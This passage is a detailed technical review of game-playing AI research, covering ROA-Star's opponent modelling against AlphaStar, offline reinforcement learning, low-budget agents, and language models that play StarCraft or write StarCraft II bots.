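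- Where ordinary training worked well, the agent usually lost its whole advantage. In thick fog, against the opponent it had trained with, it went from collecting 0.64 more items per game than an agent without a predictor to collecting 0.47 fewer.
- Where ordinary training was unstable, much of the advantage survived. The predictor had mainly helped the agent learn.

Petran and Edelkamp had only three runs per setting, and a blank map could hurt an agent simply because it is an unfamiliar input. Still, the same test would take little compute on ROA-Star. Blanking h<sub>t</sub> in games against Blink Stalkers would show whether the 52% depends on information about what the opponent is doing.

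### Could the memory have learned this alone?

Huang and colleagues argue that AlphaStar's LSTM didn't infer the opponent's plan in practice, though in principle it could have done so without a separate model. They recorded the LSTM's state and ROA-Star's h<sub>t</sub> in games against the four fixed opponents, and projected both into two dimensions. The h<sub>t</sub> values for the four opponents were indistinguishable after 30 seconds, when every player had only workers, still overlapped after three minutes, and were clearly separate after six. The LSTM's states never visibly separated.

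This is weak evidence about the LSTM. Its state has to encode everything that matters in a game, including the agent's own economy and army, so it could contain the opponent's plan even if a two-dimensional plot mostly reflects other information. A fairer test would be to train a small decoder to predict the opponent's buildings from the LSTM's state.

Evidence from a simpler game suggests that such knowledge can develop on its own. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game in which each player tries to find and capture the other's base in the fog. Although the program had no league and no network trained to predict the opponent, one of its transformer's attention heads (parts that determine which inputs to draw on) learned to focus on where the enemy base probably was. After the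 players had met but before the base was visible, the head focused on the right patch of the map or one next to it in 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guessing.

Generals.io shows how much land and how large an army each player has, which StarCraft doesn't, so the program's result doesn't show that AlphaStar's LSTM would do as well. It does mean that an explicit opponent model is worth adding only if it outperforms a well-trained memory, and the five-day experiments are the only evidence that ROA-Star's does.

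### Ten days against a home-made AlphaStar

Huang and colleagues compared the AlphaStar copy with ROA-Star after each had trained for a total of ten days. They again ran 100 games for each pair, but this time the opponents were all the players in both leagues, including exploiters.

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70% | 84% |
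| Relative population performance (RPP) | 22% | 78% |

The averages are fairly close, but the worst cases differ greatly. One player in the two leagues beat the copy's main agent 99 times in 100, and no player did nearly as well against ROA-Star's main agent. The copy's exploiters also lost ground to their main agent as training went on, while ROA-Star's league always contained some exploiters that could match its main agent.

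Because both leagues had the same hardware and time, this is good evidence that ROA-Star's changes improve a league of this size. It doesn't show that ROA-Star is better than DeepMind's original AlphaStar. In ten days, the copy's main agent learned from about 9.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps, or 5% as many as each of DeepMind's final agents. It also started from a weaker imitation policy than AlphaStar's Protoss agent.

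The smaller scale may have hurt the exploiters most. ROA-Star's main exploiters train for at most 400 million steps before they reset, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit. If the copy used the same limit, its unconditioned exploiters had a tenth as many steps to find a weakness as DeepMind's did. Han and colleagues had found the same lack of variety in their own small copy, so Tencent has now shown twice that AlphaStar's method works badly at a reduced scale. Neither result is much evidence about the method at full size. Vinyals and colleagues tested ordinary exploiters on the same map and match-up for 10<sup>10</sup> steps, about the length of Tencent's ten-day run, and found that they improved the main agents considerably.

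The choice of opponents also favours ROA-Star. Its main agent had trained against half of the players in the comparison, including exploiters with odd strategies that the copy had never met. The copy had likewise trained against exploiters that ROA-Star had never met, but these were much less varied and so less of a surprise. Results from a closed pool of agents can also be misleading about play against outside opponents, and for StarCraft the outside opponents that matter are people. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several training recipes for a program that plays a card game with hidden cards. The recipe that did best against all four outside opponents, two of them language models, finished near the bottom when the trained agents played one another.

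### Twenty games with the same professional

ROA-Star's test against humans was the most demanding of any of these systems. Huang and colleagues invited three Chinese Protoss professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, to play 20 games each against the main agent from day 50. Each played ten games on one day and ten a week later, with breaks to watch replays and plan. Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for the agent's weaknesses, and offered either a flat 100 yuan per game, which Cyan chose, or 150 for a win and 50 for a loss.

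herO, one of the best Protoss players in the world, then played two best-of-three matches. ROA-Star won the first 2–0 and lost the second 1–2. The rankings below are among Protoss professionals on the website Aligulac, which put MaNa, AlphaStar's opponent in 2018, at 13. The intervals are rough 95% ranges for the true win rate, calculated as if every game were independent.

| Opponent | Ranking | ROA-Star's score | Win rate | 95% interval |
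|---|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3–2 | 60% | 23–88% |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 | 60% | 39–78% |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed together | | 32–28 | 53% | 41–65% |

ROA-Star clearly played at about the same level as these players. Huang and colleagues also call it "superhuman", which the scores don't support. Straka and colleagues report a result that would support that word in another game, Generals.io, where their program won 189–67 against the player the game's community considers the best ever.

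ROA-Star's win rate fell as the three professionals got to know it. It won at least three of its first five games against each of them. Against Jieshi and MacSed, it finished level after 20 games, so it won at most seven of the last fifteen. Other StarCraft programs, including SCC, played series of two to five games, and a series that short would have missed ROA-Star's decline.

Huang and colleagues conclude that ROA-Star is robust because the players never found a strategy that could beat it continuously. This is partly fair, since professionals who had a week to try to break the agent did not reduce it to losing every game. But the 50% total includes the early games, before the players had learned anything, and the trend was still against the agent. Its opponent model works only within a game, and its network did not change between games, so by game 20 a player had already seen 19 games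 from the same network.

In other ways the conditions were easier than AlphaStar's on Battle.net. ROA-Star played one match-up on one map, and Huang and colleagues don't mention a camera that the agent had to move. ROA-Star has to wait at least three frames between decisions, which allows about 37 decisions in five seconds, while AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions. ROA-Star averaged under 240 APM with peaks below 800, slightly faster than AlphaStar's Protoss agent. The two agents also had no human opponent in common in their published series, so nobody can say which is stronger.

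### Did it take "orders of magnitude" less?

Huang and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that they trained ROA-Star with "orders of magnitude less resources than AlphaStar". Each ROA-Star agent used 64 V100 GPUs and 4,600 CPU cores for 50 days. The main agent learned from 4.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps, and each AlphaStar agent learned from 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup>, only 4.3 times as many.

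That ratio may overstate the difference in training. AlphaStar used every step twice, so 9.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> of its steps were new. If ROA-Star used each step once, AlphaStar's agents played only about twice as much as ROA-Star's. AlphaStar's Protoss agent also learned three match-ups. If it divided its time equally, it spent 6.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps on Protoss against Protoss, 1.4 times ROA-Star's total.

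The hardware comparison below uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, including that a V100 has a peak speed of 125 teraFLOP/s and costs $2.50 an hour.

| | AlphaStar, whole league | AlphaStar, one race | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Steps learned from, all agents | 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 7.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Peak speed of the TPUs or GPUs (petaFLOP/s) | 161 | 54 | 32 |
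| Peak speed × days | 7,100 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| CPU core-days | 2.2 million | 0.7 million | 0.9 million |
| Rental | $3.8–5.9 million | $1.3–2.0 million | $1.0–1.9 million |

Compared with AlphaStar's agents for one race, ROA-Star used about two-thirds as much GPU capacity and a quarter more CPU time. It needed more CPU time because its CPUs also chose the agents' actions, which AlphaStar did on TPUs. ROA-Star used ordinary CPUs rather than cheaper interruptible ones, so its rental cost is probably towards the top of the range. The difference reaches a factor of ten only when counting steps and comparing ROA-Star with AlphaStar's whole league, which learned all three races on several maps.

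ROA-Star used roughly as much compute as AlphaStar did for one race. Its agent was competitive with human players in a harder test than AlphaStar's, though in a narrower version of the game. ROA-Star therefore improves how well a league uses its resources, but it doesn't show that a league can be trained with little compute.

### Opponent modelling since ROA-Star

Later research on explicit opponent models has mostly used games much smaller than StarCraft II, and much of it deals with problems that ROA-Star left open. One problem is that the frozen encoder covers only the strategies in human replays. *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (Jing, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2025) offers an alternative. It trains a population of opponents that keeps growing in strength and variety, and uses it to train the opponent model. Two of its authors also worked on ROA-Star.

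They get variety from a reward that resembles ROA-Star's scouting reward turned around. A classifier q tries to tell which member of the population, k, it is watching from its history of observations and actions, h<sub>t</sub>. At each step, the member earns

log q(k | h<sub>t</sub>) − log q(k | h<sub>t−1</sub>)

in addition to its reward for playing well. If the classifier's confidence in the right answer goes from 25% to 50%, the bonus is 0.69. ROA-Star rewards an agent for recognising its opponent, while this rewards opponents for being recognisable, which pushes them towards different styles. Jing and colleagues found that opponent models trained this way coped better with unfamiliar opponents than those trained against a fixed set. The method needs no human replays, but it does need a whole population to find good strategies by playing, which in StarCraft is the expensive part.

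ROA-Star also relies on hand-picked prediction targets. Unit counts, research and hidden buildings are sensible choices for anyone who knows StarCraft. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) finds that no such choice captures an opponent's intentions in every task, and proposes a method that adapts the target to the task. Anyone applying ROA-Star's approach to another game would first have to work out what the model should predict.

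ROA-Star predicts its opponent's strategy to avoid losing to it, whereas *StratFormer* (2026) describes an agent for games with hidden information that tries to exploit its opponent's mistakes. The agent first learns to model 50 varied opponents while playing close to equilibrium, with 15% random moves so that it sees how they react to unusual play. It starts learning to exploit them only when its predictions are good enough, and how far it may stray from equilibrium depends on how exploitable the opponent is. ROA-Star might have held its early lead over Jieshi and MacSed if it could have adapted like this from one game to the next. But if they had known it was adapting, they could have set a trap by playing one way for several games and then switching.

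## Training without a league: offline learning and single-machine agents

ROA-Star needed about as much hardware as AlphaStar's agents for one race, because league training requires an enormous number of new games. Some researchers have avoided this by training only on recorded human games. Others have simplified StarCraft II until one machine can run enough games to train an agent. Both approaches need far less hardware than a league, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from games against the built-in AI.

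### Learning from recorded games alone

Offline reinforcement learning improves a policy from a fixed set of recorded games, without playing new ones. Imitation also uses recordings, but it copies winning and losing moves alike. Offline reinforcement learning uses each game's result as well, so the agent can favour choices that tended to lead to wins.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) turned offline learning into a benchmark. Its dataset contains 1.4 million online games by players above 3,500 MMR, more than 30 years of play in total. Researchers may run an agent in the game to measure its strength, but the agent may not learn from these test games. One network has to play all three races on ten maps, whereas AlphaStar had a separate network for each race.

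Their recipe starts with imitation, which produces an estimate of μ, the average policy of the human players. A value function, V<sup>μ</sup>, learns to predict who will win if people like those in the replays play on. In its simplest form, the "offline actor-critic" then changes the policy π in the direction

ρ<sub>t</sub> ( r<sub>t+1</sub> + γV<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>t</sub>) ) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

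The weight ρ<sub>t</sub> is the ratio of π to μ for the recorded action, capped at 1 as in V-trace, and γ is a discount just below 1. Suppose a player in one replay builds a new base, and V<sup>μ</sup> rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In another replay, a player in a similar position attacks, and V<sup>μ</sup> falls from 0.1 to −0.2. Training makes building the base more likely and attacking less likely.

An ordinary actor-critic keeps updating the value function to match the improving policy. When Mathieu and colleagues tried this, the agent's win rate rose and then fell. The policy had drifted into situations that didn't appear in the replays, where the value function's predictions were unreliable and no new games could correct them. Freezing V<sup>μ</sup> solved the problem, but it limits the agent to a single round of improvement on human play, whereas a league repeats that kind of improvement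 for weeks.

The best agent adds search, considering about 20 candidate actions before each move. It is based on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict the consequences of its actions. Repeated improvement failed here too, because when the researchers trained the policy on the search results, it concentrated on a few actions that the value function overrated.

Several standard offline algorithms did no better than imitation. Offline Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, won no games against the built-in Elite AI.

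### How much better than imitation?

Mathieu and colleagues rated their agents against the Elite AI and six of their own agents, all fixed, and set the Elite AI's rating at 1,000. The table also gives each agent's lowest win rate against any of these seven opponents.

| Agent | Elo | Lowest win rate | Against Elite AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with search during play | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 43% | 98% |
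| Imitation, fine-tuned on strong players' wins | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |
| Imitation | 1,380 | 25% | 88% |
| *AlphaStar's imitation stage, one network for all races* | 1,171 | 8% | 75% |
| *AlphaStar's imitation stage, fine-tuned, one network per race* | 1,545 | 44% | 94% |
| *Final AlphaStar* | 2,968 | 100% | 100% |

The offline agents won at least 90% of their games against the version of AlphaStar's imitation agent that used one network for all races, which is the weakest AlphaStar agent in the table. Better imitation accounts for about half of the best offline agent's lead over that opponent, since the new imitation agent was already 209 points ahead. The best offline agent was 93 points ahead of fine-tuned imitation, enough to win about 63% of games.

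AlphaStar's stronger imitation agents, which had a separate network for each race, rated 33 points below the best offline agent. They averaged 3,699 MMR on Battle.net. If ratings from games between programs also hold against people, the best offline agent would rate about 3,800, more than 2,000 points below the final AlphaStar. Mathieu and colleagues did not test this because their benchmark includes no human opponents.

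Training was cheap, though. The offline actor-critic learned from 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> observations, about 1/200 as many steps as AlphaStar's whole league learned from. Mathieu and colleagues don't report their hardware, but at the speed of AlphaStar's learners, training would take about two and a half days on 16 TPU boards and cost roughly $8,000.

The experiments are also the best available evidence on how many replays an AlphaStar-like agent needs. Imitation with a tenth of the dataset (about 140,000 games) did almost as well as with all of it, but performance dropped considerably with less. Using only players above 6,000 MMR cut the win rate against the Elite AI from 84% to 65%, because so few games remained. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on the best players' wins raised it to 89%. This is compatible with the earlier finding by SCC's developers that stronger players' replays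 are more useful when the number of games is similar. Together, the results favour training on a large general collection and then on a small expert one.

### Why replays rarely teach counter-strategies

An offline agent can learn how people answered cannon rushes, since the replays contain many of them. It has much more trouble learning to answer attacks on its own weaknesses, because nobody in the dataset was playing against it. The replays don't include opponents exploiting the agent's habits or players recovering from its typical mistakes.

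AlphaStar's league can change its mix of opponents whenever an exploiter finds a new weakness, but offline learning is limited to the mix that Blizzard's matchmaking produced years ago.

Suppose an agent's value function wrongly gives an untried defence a value of 0.5. An agent that plays games will try the defence, lose repeatedly and learn that its value is closer to −0.8, but an offline agent has no way to correct the error. With about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step, most of the actions it might choose are missing from even 1.4 million games.

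The result of a game is also a crude measure of how good a player's moves were. As Mathieu and colleagues point out, the winner of a game between two weak players would lose to the loser of a professional match. Their agents partly address this by taking the human player's MMR as an input during training. When the agent plays, the researchers set that input to the maximum.

Offline learning can still help find counters. It can combine good decisions from different games, and its best agents had a higher worst-case win rate than imitation agents did. But all seven opponents were fixed. An exploiter trained against one of these agents might beat it far more often, and Mathieu and colleagues did not report training one.

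### Shrinking the game: macro-actions and a two-level network

In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (2022), Liu, Pang and colleagues at Nanjing University still trained agents by having them play new games, but in a much simplified version of the game. They used one machine with 4 GPUs and 48 CPU threads.

Their agent uses an interface that resembles a mouse, in which even putting up a building takes several actions. They therefore looked for sequences that experts use all the time:

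1. Experts played 30 games as Protoss against weak built-in AIs.
2. The researchers cut the recordings into five-second fragments.
3. An algorithm called PrefixSpan found sequences that occurred frequently, such as selecting a worker, ordering a Pylon and sending the worker back to gather minerals.
4. The researchers removed useless patterns and programmed the rest as single "macro-actions".

Using macro-actions reduced the agent's choices from hundreds of actions to dozens. An agent that picked macro-actions at random won 3% of its games against the Elite AI, while one that picked ordinary actions at random won none. Those few wins give reinforcement learning something to learn from.

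The network has two levels. Every eight seconds, a controller chooses between a base policy, which handles buildings and production, and a battle policy. The chosen policy then picks one macro-action per second. A 15-minute game involves only about 110 decisions for the controller and 900 for the policies below it, which makes it easier to work out which decisions led to a win. A single network with macro-actions did almost as well against a level 2 opponent, but the hierarchy helped a lot against level 7.

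Training also relied on hand-designed rewards. The agent earned points for approaching experts' typical numbers of units and buildings, such as 16 workers and 5 Gateways, and lost points for exceeding them. It practised against levels 2 and 5 before moving to level 7, the Elite AI.

The later version has three levels of networks and learns only from wins and losses. Liu and colleagues trained it directly against the cheating AIs, because starting from the level 7 agent had worked badly. The table lists win rates for both versions and for mini-AlphaStar, the group's reduced copy of AlphaStar.

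| Built-in AI level | Two-level agent | Final three-level agent | mini-AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – | 74% |
| 2 | 100% | – | 51% |
| 3 | 99% | – | 8% |
| 4 | 97% | – | – |
| 5 | 100% | – | – |
| 6 | 90% | – | – |
| 7 (Elite) | 93% | – | 0% |
| 8 (sees the whole map) | 74% | 96% | – |
| 9 (extra resources) | 71% | 97% | – |
| 10 (both) | 43% | 94% | – |

The two-level agent took about three days to train. At the prices used for the league systems, this would cost less than $1,000, compared with at least $1.3 million to train AlphaStar's agents for one race. The network has about 50,000 weights, roughly a thousandth of the number AlphaStar uses during play.

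The agent also played a much smaller version of the game. It always played Protoss against Terran, built only two types of soldier, Zealots and Stalkers, and never expanded beyond its first base. The final agent's main strategy was a Zealot rush, an early attack that suits the main map, Simple64, because the map is very small and soldiers reach the enemy quickly. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the map by 50%, the rush required more precise execution and the agent took longer to learn it.

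Two earlier systems made similar trade-offs. TStarBot1 used 165 hand-written macro-actions, and *TStarBots* reports that it beat level 10 in over 70% of games after a day or two of training on one GPU and 3,840 CPUs. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided the game among six modules and trained only two of them. Their agent won 94% or 87% of its games against level 5, depending on whether the fog of war was on. Liu and colleagues argue that their method needs less human knowledge because it finds macro-actions automatically. This is partly true, but their experts recorded games with only the two permitted soldiers, and the researchers still had to program each macro-action.

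### Keeping most of the game on one machine

Mini-AlphaStar ran AlphaStar's design on a single machine without simplifying the actions. It won no games against the Elite AI after three days of reinforcement learning, even with 8 GPUs instead of 4. It had to choose among 564 types of action, and it started from only 90 replays on the same map. The comparison therefore shows that AlphaStar's method fails with very little data and computation, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

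Opanowicz's bachelor's thesis at the University of Wrocław, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), used a smaller machine but more replays. A single network learned from about 18,000 games and then played against the Easy and Medium AIs. Training took around ten days on one consumer GPU. The agent could use every Protoss unit and faced all three races, but only on one map.

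Its most consistent version won between 54% and 72% of games against the Medium AI, depending on the opponent's race, but at most 6% against Hard, the fifth of the ten levels. Before reinforcement learning, the imitation policy had beaten Medium in only 17% to 25% of games. So reinforcement learning can help even on one GPU when it starts from a reasonable imitation policy. However, the agent's reinforcement learning lasted only about 16 million steps, roughly 1/6,000 of the new steps each AlphaStar agent had.

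Liu's agents did far better against the built-in AI because they had much less to learn than Opanowicz's agent, which had to learn how to select units, move the camera and use the whole Protoss army.

### A Warcraft III agent and an opponent with adjustable income

A more recent agent trained on a single machine plays Warcraft III, Blizzard's 2002 strategy game. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports on the agent, which a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented on 18 October 2026. It beats the game's "insane" AI, which sees the whole map and collects double income, in 90% of games. ToraxXx trained it on one desktop computer, without human games or a hand-written strategy.

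The Warcraft III training program keeps adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent wins about half its games. The built-in AI gets more money if the agent starts winning 70% and less if the agent falls to 30%. AlphaStar's f<sub>var</sub> rule also favours evenly matched opponents, but it needs a collection of trained opponents to choose from, while the Warcraft III method needs one scripted opponent with an adjustable income.

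Income is also a smoother scale than StarCraft II's difficulty levels, which differ in kind as well as strength. The agent beats the double-income version of the opponent 90% of the time, so if the program kept the win rate near 50% until the end of training, the opponent must eventually have received more than double income.

Voss calls the method self-play, but adjusting the built-in AI's income makes sense only if the agent also trained against that AI. The 90% may therefore measure how well the agent learned to beat an opponent it had trained against. Voss doesn't say how many games were played or which races and maps were used, and reports no results against people.

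The agent receives unit positions, health and other numbers instead of an image of the screen, which saves computation, though AlphaStar's input was similar. ToraxXx also credits work on making the game run faster.

### How far the built-in AI is from an expert

The built-in AI is weak by human standards, so these win rates are less impressive than they sound. AlphaStar's fine-tuned imitation agents beat the Elite AI in 94% of games, which under Blizzard's formula would put the Elite AI at about 2,800 MMR, almost 900 points below them. The final AlphaStar agents were more than 3,000 points above the Elite AI.

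Win rates against the Elite AI also get close to 100% well below expert level, so they are little use for comparing stronger agents. In Mathieu and colleagues' table, the best offline agent wins 95% of these games and the final AlphaStar wins 100%, but their ratings differ by 1,390 points. Even that figure is imprecise, because AlphaStar won almost every game against the rated opponents.

An agent doesn't need to remember much about its opponent to beat the Elite AI, either. When Mathieu and colleagues removed the LSTM from their imitation agent, its win rate rose from 70% to 84%. The agent could still see the last known state of enemy buildings, but it had no other record of what it had scouted. This lack of memory would probably be a serious handicap against professionals, who change plans and hide buildings.

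The cheating levels are harder because they get extra resources and vision, but they are still scripted and don't adapt. Liu and colleagues say that their agent would struggle, as TStarBot1 did, against an opponent who knew its tactic and how to counter it. They report no games against people.

### A simpler game and a faster simulator

The clearest case of a low-budget agent succeeding against human players is in the game Generals.io. Straka and colleagues trained their agent without imitation, extra rewards or a population of opponents, on what they call a modest compute budget. It reached first place among more than 5,000 players, and they report that it won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings during the test.

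The agent cost little to train because its game takes little compute to run. According to *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, a developer's account of the project, a new simulator ran the game 10,000 times faster, and the agent trained for 260 billion steps, more than the 190 billion each AlphaStar agent learned from. An earlier version had started from human games, because an agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy's base and so has almost no wins to learn from.

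*Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* had already argued for choosing a convenient game, because commercial games add difficulties that have little to do with strategy. Its agents trained within hours on one GPU in CodeCraft, a simpler strategy game designed for programs to play.

StarCraft II runs much more slowly. A single machine can supply enough practice for a Zealot rush on a small map, but far less than each AlphaStar agent had.

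## Language models that play StarCraft or write programs that do

A general-purpose language model can play StarCraft without practising first, because it has already learned about the game from text. Since 2023, researchers have used these models in two ways. Some have the model play the match, with a program that describes the game to it in words and scripts that carry out its orders. Others have the model write a bot, a program that then plays the match without the model.

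The tests also use two games, StarCraft II and StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the first StarCraft. Skill in one is weak evidence of skill in the other. In the StarCraft II tests, the opponent is nearly always the built-in AI. Its difficulty levels have two conflicting sets of names, so numbers are clearer. Level 7 is the Elite AI, and levels 8 to 10 cheat.

### Orders in words, scripts for the rest

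*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, December 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, which several later systems build on. It gives a language model a written list of its resources, units, buildings and visible enemies. The model can order actions such as training five workers, putting up a building or attacking the enemy base. Scripts place the buildings and select each soldier's target.

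Language models are too slow to consult at every step of a game. The researchers therefore ask for several orders at once:

1. Collect a number of observations, K, and shorten each one, mostly with fixed rules.
2. Combine them into one summary.
3. Have the model assess the situation, infer the opponent's strategy and choose K orders.
4. Put the orders in a queue and carry out one per step.

With this method, called chain of summarization, GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games against level 5, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro won 5 and Claude 2.1 won 3. Only the two OpenAI models won more than half their games, although the abstract says that most of the models defeated level 5.

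A much smaller model, Qwen with 1.8 billion weights, won eight of 20 games after extra training for the task. That is too close to GPT-4 Turbo's 12 wins to show which model plays better. The result suggests that a player with good scripts needs only a few sensible decisions to compete at level 5.

Ma and colleagues also report that their specially trained models played as well as Gold-level human players in real-time matches. Gold is the third-lowest of Battle.net's seven leagues. The other language-model systems described here played only against programs, so this modest result is the only one against people.

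### Predicting what an order will do

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) presents StarWM-Agent, which checks orders before giving them. A language model proposes an order, and a second model, StarWM, predicts what the player will observe five seconds later. The language model then keeps or changes the order based on that prediction.

In one game, the model proposed a Supply Depot, a building that raises the limit on how many units a Terran player can have. StarWM predicted that building it would leave 50 minerals, while the player still had plenty of room under the existing limit. The model trained a worker instead.

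StarWM is a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The researchers trained it on 50,407 examples from a scripted bot's games, using eight H100 GPUs. The models that choose the orders had no StarCraft training. All the games in the table were Terran against Terran on one map.

| Built-in AI | Qwen3-8B | With StarWM | Qwen3-32B | With StarWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
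| Level 6 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Level 7 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Each figure comes from only 20 games, so a rise from 20% to 50% could be luck. But across all three levels, the larger model's wins rose from 13 to 28 out of 60 games, which is much less likely to be luck.

It is less clear that the predictions caused the improvement. When the researchers asked the smaller model to reconsider its orders without any prediction, the share of valid orders rose from 25% to 78%, and the model hit its supply limit far less often. Its win rate at level 7 rose from 0% to 5% with reconsideration alone and to 20% with StarWM's predictions, but the difference between 5% and 20% is three games.

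StarWM also models the opponent poorly. It predicted the positions of the player's own units and buildings far better than a rule that assumes nothing will move, but it predicted the enemy's slightly worse than that rule. Unlike ROA-Star's encoder, StarWM takes only the current observation as input. A version with a short history predicted enemy positions slightly better.

With the smaller model, the check raised the average decision time from 2.0 to 11.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues paused the game during each decision, as most researchers in this area do, whereas AlphaStar played on Battle.net without pauses.

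### Reusing moments from old games

EpicStar, the system in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026), gets most of its orders from memory. The memory holds 4,592 moments from five games that a scripted bot won against levels 6 and 7. At each step, EpicStar looks at moments from the same time in those games and repeats the bot's action from the most similar one. Every so often, a language model proposes further orders, which EpicStar uses when it finds nothing suitable in memory. Wu and Hu posted the paper in August 2026 but ran the tests with older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

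With GPT-4 Turbo, EpicStar won 75% of 20 games at level 5, compared with 60% for the chain of summarization. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini, EpicStar won 68% of 40 games at level 5 and 30% of 40 at level 6.

When Wu and Hu switched off the language model's proposals, EpicStar still won 60% of its games at level 5 and 18% at level 6. These were drops of three and five wins out of 40 games, which could be due to chance. So the scripted bot's recorded actions may account for most of EpicStar's strength.

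Relying on memory makes EpicStar cheap to run. It used about 75,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per game with GPT-4o mini, while the chain of summarization used about 518,000. At OpenAI's launch prices for that model, 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written, an EpicStar game would cost between one and five cents.

### A fast model with a slow planner

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided pausing StarCraft II in *JEV-Star* by dividing the work between two models. JEV, a commercial model that picks an option from a list, chooses the next order in a median of 0.42 seconds. GPT-6 Astra writes a new plan about once a minute, with a median delay of 27.6 seconds. JEV follows the old plan until the new one arrives.

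JEV alone could not beat level 2 within a 20-minute limit. It kept buying whatever it could afford, and its recorded minerals never exceeded 335. A second base costs 400, and the program listed only affordable options, so it never offered JEV one. GPT-6 Astra's plan can reserve money for a base, and the program then hides less important purchases until JEV has saved enough.

The pair won all four of its games against levels 5 to 7 in September 2026, including two at level 7, and lost one at level 8. The four wins cost an average of $3.71 each in model fees, including $3.56 for the planner.

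Two wins in two games at level 7 are compatible with a true win rate as low as 16%. The games were all Protoss against Zerg on one map, with a non-standard number of starting workers. The researchers also improved other parts of the program when they added the planner, so they can't say how much the planning helped.

Scripts still handled the details of these games. In a separate test on 35 small battle maps, the models chose each unit's moves and targets themselves and lost 98 of 105 battles. They often kept a threatened unit in place while its weapon recharged instead of backing it away. AlphaStar used a single learned policy for both unit control and strategy.

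### Live play in Brood War

In September 2026, Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, reported 171 live matches between language models in Brood War. These are some of the results:

| Model and reasoning effort | Wins–losses | APM | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
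| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |

After watching the models play each other, Swerdlow judged that none of them, including the unbeaten one, played above beginner level. He thought a beginner using a photon rush (another name for the cannon rush that troubled AlphaStar) would have won every game.

The models lost many games because they acted too slowly. Sending a single worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers was effective because the opposing model often took dozens of seconds to respond. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands and never produced a soldier.

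Poor coordination was another problem. OpenAI's models often split the economy, army production and army control among sub-agents that barely communicated. The army-control sub-agent sent each new soldier to attack alone while the others were planning a larger force.

Acting faster did not reliably help. GPT-6 Astra won more games at higher reasoning effort, when it acted less often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worst at its highest setting. With 18 games per setting, both patterns are uncertain.

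GPT-6 Astra does much better against other models when time doesn't matter. Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *TextCraft* that in November 2026 it won 96 of 100 games of a simpler text-based strategy game that waits for both players' orders.

### Writing a StarCraft II bot in advance

A bot that the model writes before the match has no such delay, because ordinary code makes all the decisions during play. The model can take hours to write and test the bot.

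In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding models a description of StarCraft II, its raw interface and an empty file. They supplied no example bot, bot-writing library or time limit. Each model wrote a program, ran practice games, changed the program and decided when to stop. The finished bot played 16 games on unfamiliar maps against opponents of the level it had practised against. The table gives average win rates from this test, published in September 2026.

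| Built-in AI | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | – | 100% | – |
| Level 6 | – | 64% | – |
| Level 7 | 0% | 59% | 92% |
| Level 10 | – | 0% | 69% |

Bots written by the same model varied widely around its average. GPT-6 Astra's three bots for level 10 won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games each. The best of them also won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. Bots it had written for level 7 won at most one game in six at level 10, so a bot's strength depended heavily on the opponent it had practised against.

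Much of the work resembled ordinary debugging. After its bot won a game with barely any time left, one model reran the game with extra logging and found that the army was wandering around because it had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The model added a systematic search of the map, and the bot won the repeat in a third of the time. That bot won 14 of its 16 final games.

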